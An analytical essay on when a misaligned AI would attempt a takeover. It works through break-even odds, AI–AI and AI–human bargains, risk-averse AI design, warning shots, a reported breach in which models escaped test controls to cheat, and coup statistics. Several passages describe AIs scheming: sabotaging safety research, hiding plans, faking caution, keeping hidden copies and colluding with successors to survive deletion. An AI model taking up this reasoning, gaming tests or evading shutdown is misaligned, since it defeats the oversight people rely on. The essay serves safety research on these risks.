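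The goals might also match without any interference, as Hubinger argued. Carlsmith expects GPT-6's values to be much closer to GPT-8's than to a human's, and finds this one of the more worrying possibilities. But he adds that different training could strongly shape AIs' motivations and make them diverge more than human values do.

*Making deals with early schemers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is more doubtful that an early misaligned AI could rely on its successors. If developers couldn't give the AI the goals they intended, it is unclear why the AI would do better with its successor while working in secret and with less feedback. It may also not have had time to work out what it values, in which case it wouldn't know what goal to pass on.

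Yet Redwood Research doesn't conclude that such an AI would attack. Its essay opens with a fictional model, CoCo-Q, that wants to take power in 2028 but knows it has no reasonable chance. CoCo-Q finds several security flaws in its data centre, but none gives it a plan promising enough to justify the risk of being caught. It sabotages safety research instead and never attempts a takeover. A more capable misaligned successor, deployed nine months later, eventually brings one about.

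Like the AIs in titotal's model, CoCo-Q has a deadline, but it also has options besides attempting a takeover. titotal's formula counts only the AI's own victory, so even a 1% chance of winning is better than any alternative. An AI that can improve a successor's chances, and thinks the successor might share some of its aims, loses that influence if it makes a hopeless attempt and gets caught.

### Bargains between AIs and with humans

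AIs with different goals might also agree to cooperate, which would end the pressure from rivals. titotal doubts that such agreements would last, because even a tiny advantage from attacking first can create a prisoner's dilemma. In titotal's example, two AIs each score 50 if both wait and grow. If one attacks first, it scores 51 and the other scores 10. If both attack, each scores 20. Each AI scores more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 20 instead of 50.

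A commenter replied that the AIs could agree on a shared goal instead. An AI that wanted red paperclips and one that wanted blue ones might make purple paperclips together, or divide the universe in proportion to their strength. *freeing thucydides* argues that agreement is possible even if the two goals can't be combined, because rational agents would prefer a suitably weighted lottery to a costly fight. If two equally strong AIs would destroy a fifth of the world's resources by fighting, each can expect 40% of the original resources from a war, but 50% from tossing a coin for everything.

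This is a good answer to the claim that AIs with incompatible goals must fight. But it doesn't explain why the AI that loses the toss would hand everything over. Another commenter on titotal's model pointed out that human superpowers can't secure world peace just by signing a contract. AIs might do better if they could inspect each other's code to check that the other would keep its promise. In AI Futures Project's story, Agent-4 and a Chinese model guard against betrayal by merging into one system made up of copies of both.

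A bargain with a future AI is harder still. GPT-6 could leave a security flaw for GPT-8 to use in return for a share of the power, but GPT-8 could use the flaw and give nothing back. Yudkowsky thinks sufficiently clever AIs could keep such bargains by predicting each other's reasoning. Carlsmith takes the possibility seriously but suspects that Yudkowsky is imagining AIs vastly more capable than humans. He isn't sure that somewhat superhuman systems could make such bargains work in a world that humans still control.

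Humans are easier to bargain with in one respect, because they already exist. Redwood Research proposes offering early misaligned AIs compensation for revealing their misalignment and helping make later systems safe. The payment would go to a foundation that represented the AI's interests, and most of it would stay in escrow until people could check whether the AI had kept its word. An AI with a 1% chance of taking over might do well to accept. If it valued resources in proportion to their amount and thought humans were only 50% likely to pay, an offer of 5% of the future's resources would still be worth more to it than attempting a takeover.

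The main obstacle is again that the AI may not be able to trust the promise. It would have to reveal itself before receiving most of the payment, and it couldn't easily take humans to court if they then retrained it. A commenter on the original forum post listed options that don't require a formal deal, such as seeking legal rights or writing down arguments for its values, which might survive its deletion. These options are most attractive to an AI with very poor odds of taking over. Although a 1% chance of victory is better than nothing, an AI that has something to offer humans may have other choices.

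## How sure the agent needs to be depends on what it has to lose

An AI that could make a deal with humans, or prosper among them, gives something up when it attempts a takeover. The more it would give up, and the more it would mind the loss, the better its odds must be before it tries. Much of the disagreement about how patient an AI would be comes from different assumptions about what it has to lose. People who expect it to insist on near-certainty tend to assume it has a lot to lose, while those who expect it to gamble tend to assume almost nothing.

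### The break-even odds

Suppose an AI places a value W on a successful takeover, F on a failed one and N on the best thing it can do without an attempt. If its chance of success is p, the expected value of an attempt is pW + (1 − p)F. The AI does better by making the attempt if

pW + (1 − p)F > N.

Solving for p gives the break-even odds:

p > (N − F) / (W − F).

The numerator is what the AI loses if it tries and fails instead of staying out, and the denominator is the difference between winning and failing. Intelligence doesn't appear in the formula, although a smarter AI may find a better plan, which raises p.

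Now suppose the AI can safely keep 1% of all resources if it leaves humans in control, and would get everything by winning and nothing by failing. (These numbers, like the others worked out below, are only illustrations.) Its break-even odds depend on how much value it gets from a share x of all resources:

- If value is proportional to x, owning everything is a hundred times as good as owning 1%. The break-even odds are 1%.
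- If value is the square root of x, owning everything is only ten times as good. The break-even odds are 10%.
- If value is x/(x + 0.001), the AI is quickly satisfied, and 1% of all resources already gives it 91% of the value of owning everything. The break-even odds are 91%.

The AI with the 90% plan should therefore go ahead in the first two cases and hold back in the third, where the decision is close, even though its plan, beliefs and intelligence are the same in all three.

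Economists would call the first AI risk-neutral in resources, because each extra unit is worth as much to it as the last, and the other two risk-averse, because each extra unit is worth less to them. This kind of risk aversion doesn't involve fear, and it makes an AI cautious only if the AI has something to lose, as the next table shows.

| Share the AI can safely keep | Break-even odds, value proportional to x | Square root of x | Quickly satisfied |
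|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 50% | 71% | 99.9% |

Even the quickly satisfied AI would accept a 10% chance of success if it could otherwise keep only 0.01% of all resources. Its break-even odds also depend on how secure its current share is. If there is a 20% chance that humans will shut the AI down and take away its 1%, those odds fall from 91% to 73%, and it should launch the plan with a 90% chance of success.

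Nobody knows which kind of values a misaligned superintelligence would have. The familiar example of an AI that makes as many paperclips as possible assumes values proportional to resources and a goal that covers the whole reachable future. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* calls the argument for such far-reaching goals a weak point in the classic case for AI risk. Companies will train AIs on tasks such as making money over the next year, which gives the AIs a reason to care about that year, but not directly about other galaxies. An AI could also have both kinds of values. If half of the value it places on owning everything comes from a quickly satisfied want and half from an insatiable one, its break-even odds are 46%, so it would accept odds that an AI whose wants were all satisfied would refuse.

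### What goes into the three values

Carlsmith's framework divides the same comparison into five factors. The value of the "best benign alternative", the AI's favourite plan that doesn't involve a takeover, corresponds to N. Ambition is how much the AI values the world it would control after winning. Inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to win, as when someone wants the money in a bank but won't steal it. Ambition and inhibition together determine W. The chance of success and the AI's aversion to a failed attempt correspond to p and F.

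An AI's ambition depends on the kind of takeover available to it. Carlsmith points out that a person might like to be handed a flourishing kingdom but not want it if they could get it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. If a takeover would destroy half of all resources, the risk-neutral AI's break-even odds double from 1% to 2%, and the square-root AI's rise from 10% to 14%. The quickly satisfied AI's break-even odds stay at about 91%, because half of everything is almost as good to it as everything. So the prospect of damage does little to deter any of these AIs.

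An AI might also want several things, and a takeover would interrupt some of them. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make one paperclip and to spend the next week with their family. A month of hacking and construction would make them more certain that the paperclip exists, but they would probably rather stay at home and be slightly less certain.

The formula also shows why Bostrom's AI with its one paperclip needs such an easy victory. Suppose the AI is 99.9% sure that the paperclip exists. Winning would make it completely sure, and failing would mean losing the paperclip. Its break-even odds are then 99.9%, so even a 1% risk of failure is far too high.

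One commenter on the framework guessed that the alternative to takeover would be worth almost nothing to a misaligned AI, because its values would hardly overlap with human ones and humans would fail to commit to sharing the future with it. The top rows of the table would then apply, and the AI would act on poor odds whatever the shape of its values. The commenter also expected that attempts to arrange an AI's incentives would go wrong, because the AI would look for plans that seem harmless but shift the balance of power in its favour. This is a serious worry if people can't monitor the AI well, but a weaker one if the AI wants something humans can easily provide, since even 1% of all resources would be an enormous amount.

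### Getting rich instead

An AI has several ways to pursue an unusual goal without attempting a takeover. It could sell its work and buy what it wants, openly try to persuade people that its goal is worth supporting, or bargain for a share of resources in return for cooperating. It could also gain influence lawfully by running companies or advising governments. Any of these raises N, and so raises the odds of success the AI should require before it attempts a takeover.

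Matthew Barnett, commenting on Carlsmith's framework in 2024, argued that such options would usually be better for the AI than a violent takeover. An AI that wanted paperclips could campaign for the right to own its labour, then sell its services and buy a huge number of paperclips. A war would use up resources and give everyone else a reason to fight back, including other AIs whose goals the attacker threatened. If the attempt failed, the AI would lose everything it had. Barnett pointed out that people also have different values, yet they trade and compromise far more often than they try to conquer each other.

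Kokotajlo replied that the classic argument is only about AIs that can take over easily and almost without risk. Such an AI would expect to lose little from war. Comparing it with humans doesn't help much, because hardly any human has ever had a 99% chance of conquering the world. Peace among people is better evidence of how agents behave when their odds are poor and their opponents are about as strong as they are.

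Barnett answered that a takeover can be easy and still not worthwhile. As an AI grows stronger, a takeover gets easier, but the AI may also get more through compromise, which would leave it less to gain by fighting. Suppose a risk-neutral AI already owns 99.999% of everything. It would need a 99.999% chance of success just to break even, and an attempt that used up a hundredth of a percent of its wealth wouldn't be worth making even if success were guaranteed. An AI that grows rich peacefully therefore has good reason to become extremely cautious.

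This argument is sound within its limits, but it counts only what humans own as the gain from a takeover. Critics in a related discussion objected that the remaining humans could use their small share to build a rival, and that an AI might want the matter of the Earth, which it couldn't take apart without killing the people who live there. Either would make the last 0.001% worth much more than its market price. The AI would also have to get rich first, and it can't count on that if it expects people to stop it from owning what it earns or to switch it off next month.

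Barnett accepted that his argument doesn't cover a lawful and peaceful transfer of control. Kokotajlo gave an extreme example in which AIs get politicians to legalise the heat pollution from self-replicating factories, which then boil the oceans. An AI that preferred persuasion to force would avoid the risks of war, but people could still die.

### Why bargains might break down

Goldstein uses a standard model of war to apply the argument against costly fights to humans and AIs. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and the winner would take the rest. If an AI has a 30% chance of winning, fighting would give it 24% of the original resources on average, and humans 56%. Any agreement that gives the AI between 24% and 44% is therefore better for both sides than war, at least if both are risk-neutral.

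The terms get much worse for humans as the AI gets stronger. By the same calculation, a risk-neutral AI with a 90% chance of winning would want at least 72% of everything, while a quickly satisfied AI with the same chance would settle for just under 1%. In this model, people have reason to hope that a misaligned AI is easily satisfied, because a deal with an insatiable one could mean giving up most of the future.

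A deal also requires the two sides to roughly agree on who would win. If the AI and the humans each think they have a 70% chance, each expects war to get it 56% of the resources. Together that makes 112%, so no division will satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AIs. People find AI abilities hard to measure, the two sides may analyse evidence very differently, and there would be no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Some people might assume that AIs will always be docile, and in effect put the humans' chance of winning at 100%. Each side would also have a reason to bluff.

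Goldstein adds that some agreements would themselves cause the kind of future shift in power that can make promises hard to believe. If an AI accepts an off switch, it has less power to defend the rest of the agreement. Humans have the same problem if they let the AI improve itself without limit. A compromise that allows a little self-improvement still shifts power slightly.

The two sides might also fail to keep a conflict small. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and only 0.1 from a total one. But a side gets nothing if it holds back and its opponent doesn't, so each will hold back only if it expects the other to. Human enemies have often relied on obvious stopping points to limit wars, such as coastlines or a ban on nuclear weapons. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory for humans to spare in return. If so, even a modest move, such as seizing one data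 centre to demand better terms, could be nearly as dangerous to the AI as a takeover attempt.

AIs might find better ways to make promises credible. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists building tools that would let others inspect an AI's commitments, and training successors to follow an agreed approach to bargaining. Humans would still have to trust the tools, which is hard if the AI understands them better than humans do.

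Goldstein limits the model to AIs with roughly human-level power. He compares conflict between very unequal sides to people stepping on anthills, where the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting and has no reason to bargain. His analysis therefore applies best to an AI that could plausibly lose, and much less to one with a decisive strategic advantage.

### Making caution part of the design

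If how sure an AI needs to be depends on its values, developers could try to give it values that make it require near-certainty of success before attempting a takeover. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AIs to be risk-averse in resources and then paying them to cooperate. A risk-neutral misaligned AI with a 50% chance of taking over would want more than half of the universe in exchange for cooperating, while a sufficiently risk-averse one might accept a few hundred dollars.

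In their main example, the AI's utility from wealth of w dollars is

1 − e^(−0.01w).

Utility can never exceed 1, however rich the AI gets. A guaranteed $100 gives it 63% of the maximum utility, and a guaranteed $800 gives it 99.97%. If a failed takeover would leave it with nothing, these percentages are also the chances of success it needs to break even. An AI guaranteed $800 would therefore attempt a takeover only if it thought its chance of success was above 99.97%. This is the patient AI that demands near-certainty, but its demand comes from training.

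The payment has to be believable, but it needn't be large. Thornley and MacAskill consider an AI that has a 50% chance of taking over and thinks humans are only 51% likely to pay. An offer worth about $394 in total, or roughly 10 cents a day, would be enough to deter it. The AI with the 90% plan would need to be more confident of being paid. If it were 95% sure, about $294 would deter it. If it were only 89% sure, no sum would, because it values an 89% chance of even infinite wealth less than a 90% chance of victory.

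The proposal therefore can't restrain an AI that is more confident of winning than of getting paid. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, and hope that weaker AIs would do safety research or reveal their misalignment before such an AI exists. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that risk-averse AIs would rebel only when nobody could stop them, so people would get no warning shots. The reply was that an AI paid to reveal its misalignment would give similar evidence without the damage. That is plausible, although a failed takeover would probably frighten more people than an AI admitting its misalignment in a laboratory.

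Too much risk aversion is also a problem, because an extremely risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. Much weaker risk aversion could still deter a takeover. Thornley and MacAskill describe an AI that is almost risk-neutral about gambles of around $1,000 but would give up a 50% chance of taking over for a 51% chance of $3.94 million. Developers therefore have a wide range of suitable levels of risk aversion to aim for.

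These preferences would lead an AI to choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the universe, and a clever AI might decide that they are silly. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the preferences are unusual but consistent, so nobody could exploit them with a series of trades that left the AI worse off. Facing the same choice many times wouldn't change the AI's mind either. Some risk-averse agents refuse one favourable bet but accept a hundred of them, because their luck should even out. With the kind of risk aversion Thornley and MacAskill recommend, an agent that refuses each bet separately will also refuse the whole set, provided the bets are independent.

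A harder problem is that developers can train an AI only on small gambles and must hope that its caution carries over to enormous ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to choose cautiously when the stakes were low. The model's caution partly carried over to questions about astronomical sums.

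Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach caution as a character trait instead. They gave one copy of a model a written description of a risk-averse character, then trained a second copy to respond as the first would, without the description. They trained the model on open-ended decisions and tested it on choices between numerical gambles. In one question, the intended answer was to choose an 86% chance of winning $28,000 over a 78% chance of winning $890,000, with a loss of $70,000 otherwise.

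Both Gemma models learned to choose about as cautiously as the copies that had the description, while the two Qwen models improved much less. When the questions took a different form, such as having the model act through a software tool, the best versions of the two Qwen models gave the intended answer 90% and 95% of the time. Qwen models trained directly on numerical gambles did so only 46–57% of the time. On the Gemma models, direct training worked at least as well as character training. The larger Gemma model also became so cautious that it turned down gambles it should have taken, and all four models developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards.

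Ordinary safety training may already have a similar effect. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse. A 10% increase in a model's ethics score went with a 2–8% fall in its appetite for risk.

These experiments show that developers can change how models answer questions about gambles. They are much weaker evidence about what an AI would do with a real chance of taking over, because none of the models had anything to gain or lose. A misaligned AI that understood its training could also pretend to be cautious. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge this risk, but they can't test for it directly because nobody can safely give an AI a real chance to take over.

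### Caution about goals and caution about people

In *Humble Superintelligence*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) suggests a broader kind of restraint, which is to design a superintelligence to be humble, cautious and multilateral. A humble AI would treat people who disagree with it the way a good philosophy professor treats a student with an unusual reading of Kant. The professor could win any argument but accepts that the student might be right. A cautious AI would take a small step, see how others react, and then reassess. A multilateral AI would seek the support of humans and other AIs before acting, without manipulating them.

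Schwitzgebel's main reason is that ordinary theories of rational choice have every agent decide for the whole world. If any one person can carry out an action that 99% of people think is a mistake, a single person who disagrees can impose it on everyone. The AI he describes would often refrain from disruptive actions even when it calculated that they were worth taking. In Carlsmith's terms, it has a very strong inhibition, so even a 99.99% chance of success wouldn't be enough for it to act.

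The difficulty is giving an AI this disposition. An AI that sincerely wanted people's consent before making any large change would hardly be misaligned in the sense that matters here. Schwitzgebel is therefore proposing a way to avoid the problem, not predicting what an AI that already has a catastrophic goal would do. A reader also worried about his suggestion that such an AI might resemble a Daoist who values humans as a nature lover values wild animals, because people who love wild animals still manage them, often without their consent.

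Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, argues that many predictions of catastrophe assume an AI that treats its own conclusions as infallible. Such an AI would carry on with a plan even after its makers told it the plan was terrible. Loosemore thinks it would never become very intelligent, because it would act with certainty while knowing that its reasoning was unreliable.

This is a good objection to some stories, such as Bostrom's about the electrodes in the sponsor's brain. If the AI's goal is to do what people want, their horror at its plan is strong evidence that it has misunderstood them. But if its goal is to make paperclips, it learns only that people will resist, which is a reason to hide the plan.

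One reader asked Loosemore whether an AI could account for every kind of uncertainty, investigate until its confidence passed some threshold, and then act without asking anyone. His argument doesn't seem to rule this out. An AI that knows it can make mistakes might lower its estimate of a plan's success from 95% to 90%, but this wouldn't change its break-even odds. A risk-neutral AI that needed only a 1% chance of success would still go ahead.

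The same objection applies to risk aversion, because an AI can be very careful about achieving its goal while taking no care to avoid harming people. Human deaths affect the break-even odds only if the AI cares about them or expects them to get in its way. Risk aversion can even give an AI a reason to attack. For example, an AI might be risk-averse about the number of paperclips in the world. If it cooperates, that number depends on unpredictable events, and a takeover might make it more certain. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that slightly higher payments would outweigh this incentive.

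They are more worried about an AI that is risk-averse about human welfare and values nothing else. It might drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of an even worse fate. They therefore advise companies not to combine their kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare, unless the AI's respect for rules, laws and human instructions limits how it pursues that goal.

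## What a failed attempt would cost the AI

An AI's break-even odds also depend on what happens to it if its attempt fails. People who expect it to wait for near-certainty usually assume failure would ruin it, while those who expect it to gamble usually assume it would recover.

Suppose two AIs both value victory at 100, but the ambitious one values its best peaceful alternative at 10 and the easily satisfied one values its own at 91. These numbers and the others worked out below are illustrations. After a failed takeover attempt, each AI either loses everything or goes back to its peaceful alternative.

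| Chance that a failure costs the AI everything | Break-even odds, ambitious AI | Break-even odds, easily satisfied AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 1% | 50% |
| 50% | 5% | 83% |
| 100% | 10% | 91% |

The AI with the 90% plan should go ahead in every case except the last, where the AI is easily satisfied and failure is sure to ruin it. If failure does it no harm, even an AI with a lot to lose has no reason to be cautious.

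### From a failure to the end of the AI

For people to end an AI's chances after a failed attempt, roughly four things have to happen:

1. They notice that something has gone wrong.
2. They recognise it as an attempt to take control, and not a bug or an ordinary crime.
3. They are able to remove the AI, including any copies that could carry on.
4. They act on what they have learned, by shutting the AI down and not building another like it.

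If each step has a one-in-three chance of happening once the earlier ones have, people complete all four after only one in 81 failed attempts. By the formula for repeated attempts, an AI with a 10% chance of success per attempt then eventually wins 90% of the time. If each step instead has an 80% chance, people complete all four after 41% of failed attempts, and the same AI eventually wins only about 21% of the time. So an AI with a poor plan can rely on retries only if people are bad at all four steps or almost always fail at one of them.

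A failed attempt can be fatal to the AI's goal even if nobody recognises it as an attempt. For example, a company might retrain the model to fix what it thinks is a bug, and change the model's goal in the process.

The third step depends on where the copies are. In July 2026, members of the US House proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). This power would work well against a model that runs only in its developer's data centres, but it would do little against one with hidden copies abroad, like Agent-4 in AI Futures Project's story.

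How much a given response costs the AI also depends on what the AI cares about.

| What people do after the failure | Cost to an AI that wants to survive | Cost to an AI whose successors will share its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because they didn't notice | Only the resources it used | Only the resources it used |
| Delete the AI and train another in the same way | Everything | Fairly little |
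| Delete the AI and stop building advanced AI | Everything | Nearly everything |

The threat of deletion should deter a selfish AI, but for an AI that trusts its successors, the main deterrent would be a lasting change in human policy.

### The case that failure would be ruinous

One participant in the discussion under *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, a 2025 post by someone with a background in social science and national security, expected a policy change of that kind. The participant thought that once people had fought a "war" with an AI and won, the danger would no longer be speculative, and they might find the political will to stop AI development. Some influential people already say that their support for strict rules depends on evidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that much more significant action may become justified, but that this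 will depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

A failed attempt could also turn other AIs against the AI that made it. They would learn its goals while it was weak, and titotal expects rival AIs to help humans stop whichever AI is closest to winning. Even its own copies might not stay loyal. The semi-outsider review points out that identical twins don't automatically cooperate, and that separate instances of an AI might fight one another to avoid being switched off. If so, humans could offer to keep some copies running in return for help finding the others.

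This is plausible but speculative. Rivals might instead use the confusion to make their own attempts, particularly if they expected humans to crack down on every AI afterwards. The AI that attacked first would do worst if its rivals thought humans would win.

How much an AI would lose by failing also affects what people can learn from a period of peace. The reviewer argues that an AI that could start a war with humanity and perhaps win it, but does nothing hostile, is fairly likely to be harmless. Suppose people initially think an AI is 50% likely to be hostile. If a hostile AI would have had a 60% chance of making an attempt by now, its inaction should lower their estimate to 29%. But if a hostile AI would lose so much by failing that it would have had only a 5% chance of trying, the estimate should fall only to 49%. A harsh and reliable response to failed attempts would therefore prevent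 some attempts, but it would also make good behaviour weaker evidence that an AI is harmless.

### Why people might explain the failure away

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a warning shot would be clear enough to produce such a response. In their August 2025 online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that people used to expect the world to pay attention if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. AIs had since done both in laboratory tests, and there was little reaction. The AIs had tried to escape only occasionally and in contrived situations, so people could easily suppose that they were playing a role.

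Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to continue as AIs improve. A slightly more competent escape attempt won't be news after people have heard about several others. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence also doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, so the damage doesn't have to grow in proportion to ability.

People could draw the wrong lesson even from an unmistakable disaster. If a terrorist used an AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that the world urgently needed a better AI to defend against pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to COVID-19. They think the mere possibility that the virus came from a laboratory should have led governments to ban research that makes viruses more lethal or infectious, but most of it continued. They also mention the September 11 attacks, after which the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because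 some officials already wanted to. On this view, a shock mostly helps people who already have a plan.

People might also respond without understanding what went wrong. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when an AI misbehaves, its developer can't trace the cause in this way and instead retrains the AI until the behaviour is rare. Such a response would help a misaligned AI only if its goal survived the retraining.

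A failure can go unrecognised even when it kills people. One essay on the Effective Altruism Forum imagines an AI that runs machines in intensive-care units and decides that costs and suffering would be lowest if the patients were dead. The deaths come to light one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a bad software update, and one victim's relative suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest. Even if people accept the true story, some may ask whether doctors should have kept the patients alive at all.

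One forum commenter adds that people infer that an event was a "warning shot" rather than observe it directly. By definition, nothing terrible happened, so some will say that disaster was close and others that the danger was exaggerated. Both reactions are common after near misses in industry, where staff often get used to small faults until several combine.

### When a warning leads to action

An analysis on LessWrong, another discussion forum, sets out eight conditions for a warning shot to produce an effective response to the danger of superintelligence:

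- It has to be likely enough to happen at all.
- It has to come early enough for people to react.
- It must make a strong impression.
- It must be sudden, so that people don't get used to the harm gradually.
- It must surprise people enough to make them reconsider their beliefs.
- People must attribute it to AI.
- It must turn them against further AI development, rather than in favour of AI defences.
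- A suitable policy must be available, with well-placed people to argue for it.

The analysis illustrates the third condition with two cyberattacks that didn't involve AI. In both cases, people responded to the disruption they could feel rather than to the sophistication of the attack. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. They did no physical damage, but the company shut down the pipeline, and motorists queued to panic-buy petrol.

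An engineered pandemic would make a strong impression, but people might never establish that an AI had helped to cause it. They would probably use AI to fight it, which could make AI more popular. According to the analysis, there may well be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response.

Most of its cases involve people using AI, and it leaves AIs that act on their own for later work. An open takeover attempt would better meet several of the conditions, because it would be sudden and frightening and people would probably know that an AI was responsible. The main doubt is whether it would come early enough. But an AI that expected to need several attempts could choose methods that meet the conditions poorly, such as an attack that looks like the work of a foreign government. Ruling out every method that people would immediately recognise could lower its chance of success.

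The conditions are also stricter than needed to deter a selfish AI, because a company can delete a model without any change in public opinion or national policy. The wider response matters more to the model's successors and to other AIs.

A more hopeful 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that warnings have become more likely, because AIs have uneven abilities and might make clumsy attempts before developers retrain or replace them. The post accepts that people could respond badly, but treats this as a reason to prepare. If governments and companies decide in advance how to respond to particular kinds of incident, panic and commercial interests will influence them less. Such preparation also makes a failed attempt look worse to the AI, provided that it knows about the plans and believes they will be carried out.

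### The response to the Hugging Face breach

An incident soon tested some of these predictions. In July 2026, OpenAI models got past their controls during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were mostly trying to cheat on the test, so this was not a takeover attempt, but the response gives some idea of how people might react to one.

People were slow to notice the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to a letter from ten House members, described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, the company didn't know about the breach for roughly a week.

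In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It says that it quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible once it understood what had happened, and that it delayed some training runs while preparing for a forthcoming model, Astra.

Politicians did respond, but they were divided. The ten House members also spoke of "warning shots" and asked for immediate legislation, just before a recess that would last through the midterm elections. That same week, President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax". Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. It adds that Congress did little after a bipartisan group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI development and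 safeguards in 2024. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators at a hearing on 30 September disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead.

If the model had been attempting a takeover, failure would have been a serious setback for it, since it lost its freedom to act within weeks. A successor with the same goal would have lost much less, because the company was still building new models. People would presumably have reacted more strongly if the models had killed someone or tried to seize power. Still, the incident supports the view that people will punish the AI that fails more reliably than they will stop building others.

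### One try for humans, many for the AI

Two common claims seem to conflict here. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans get only one try at aligning an AI that could defeat them. In a passage that the semi-outsider review quotes, they say that engineers can safely test their methods only before an AI is able to kill everyone, but that the methods have to work on the first try once it can. Under the retry argument, however, the AI can fail repeatedly.

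The claim that humans get only one try counts human failures, in which an AI they have built wins and nobody is left to correct the mistake. The claim that an AI can retry counts the AI's failures, which are attempts that humans defeat. If an AI is certain to win, it needs only one attempt, so the one-try claim is at its strongest and retries are irrelevant. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the AI can survive failure, both claims hold in a weaker form, because humans may defeat many attempts but can't recover from the first one that succeeds.

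However, a defeated attempt also lets humans try again, by building a safer successor. Suppose developers build four generations of AI with a 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% chance of taking over. Each makes one attempt, and people delete it if it fails. After each failure, people have some chance of solving the problem for good, either by aligning later AIs or by not building them.

| Chance that people solve the problem after each failure | Chance that the first AI takes over | Chance that any of the four takes over |
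|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 67% |
| 80% | 10% | 17% |

The first AI's own chance of success is 10% in both rows, because people delete it if it fails. But if later AIs share its goal, the chance that the goal is eventually achieved is 67% when people learn slowly and 17% when they learn quickly. An AI that cares only about its goal would therefore get its second chance mostly through its successors.

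The example assumes that people can learn the right lesson from an AI that was too weak to win. In the discussion under the review, a defender of the one-try claim accepted that such an AI might start a war for foolish reasons, but denied that this would disprove the claim. Tools that can restrain an AI of nearly human ability might not work on a much smarter one. An AI that gambles on a 10% chance of winning may also behave differently from one that can see it has a 95% chance. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to testing whether a colleague would make a good dictator by putting him in charge of a town for a while. He knows that the townspeople can throw him out, so his good conduct there doesn't show what he would do with an army.

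An alignment researcher who debated this with supporters of the book expects a long series of models instead, each a little more capable and more trusted than the last. If some of them had hostile goals, he would expect growing failures, and he thinks a method that worked on one model would be unlikely to fail completely on the next. He accepts that people might explain all of these failures away, in which case humanity would have missed many chances.

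His reply is good if abilities grow gradually and AIs don't hide their intentions. It is weaker if the early failures come mainly from reckless AIs, because fixing those failures wouldn't show whether the methods work on a patient AI. Gradual progress gives people more chances to learn, but the first AI that is sure of winning would still put them in a situation they had never been able to test.

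### What coups suggest

Human plotters face a similar choice, and they often act when success is far from certain. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 attempts by soldiers or other members of the state to overthrow its leader illegally, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. They counted an attempt as a success if the plotters held power for at least seven days, so the Soviet coup of 1991, which removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, was a failure.

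The figure has barely changed since. In *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, Zhu (2024) used an updated version of the same dataset and found 245 successes in 491 attempts, or 49.9%. Powell announced in August 2026 that updates would revise the data substantially, so these numbers may change.

Failed coup plotters risk prison, exile or death, and their families sometimes suffer too. Zhu suggests that the prize for success and the punishment for failure may matter about equally to plotters, who would then need at least a 50% chance of success to go ahead. Some would accept lower odds because they are acting to save themselves. Idi Amin, for example, seized power in Uganda in 1971 while the president was trying to remove him from his command.

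We can't infer the lowest odds that plotters would accept from the average success rate. If they went ahead whenever they had at least a 20% chance, and their chances were spread evenly between 20% and 80%, about half of the attempts would succeed. Plotters may also be overconfident, so some who failed might have put their chances at 90%. Most would-be plotters apparently did wait, though not for certainty. Zhu calculates that there was only about one attempt for every 25 years of a country's history, and argues that plotters choose their moments carefully.

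An officer's willingness to act on even odds is weak evidence about an AI that could get near-certainty by waiting. An officer who waits ten years for better odds may have retired by then, and he can probably never reach 99.99% anyway. He also can't copy himself, and he may want power, safety or revenge in ways that an AI doesn't.

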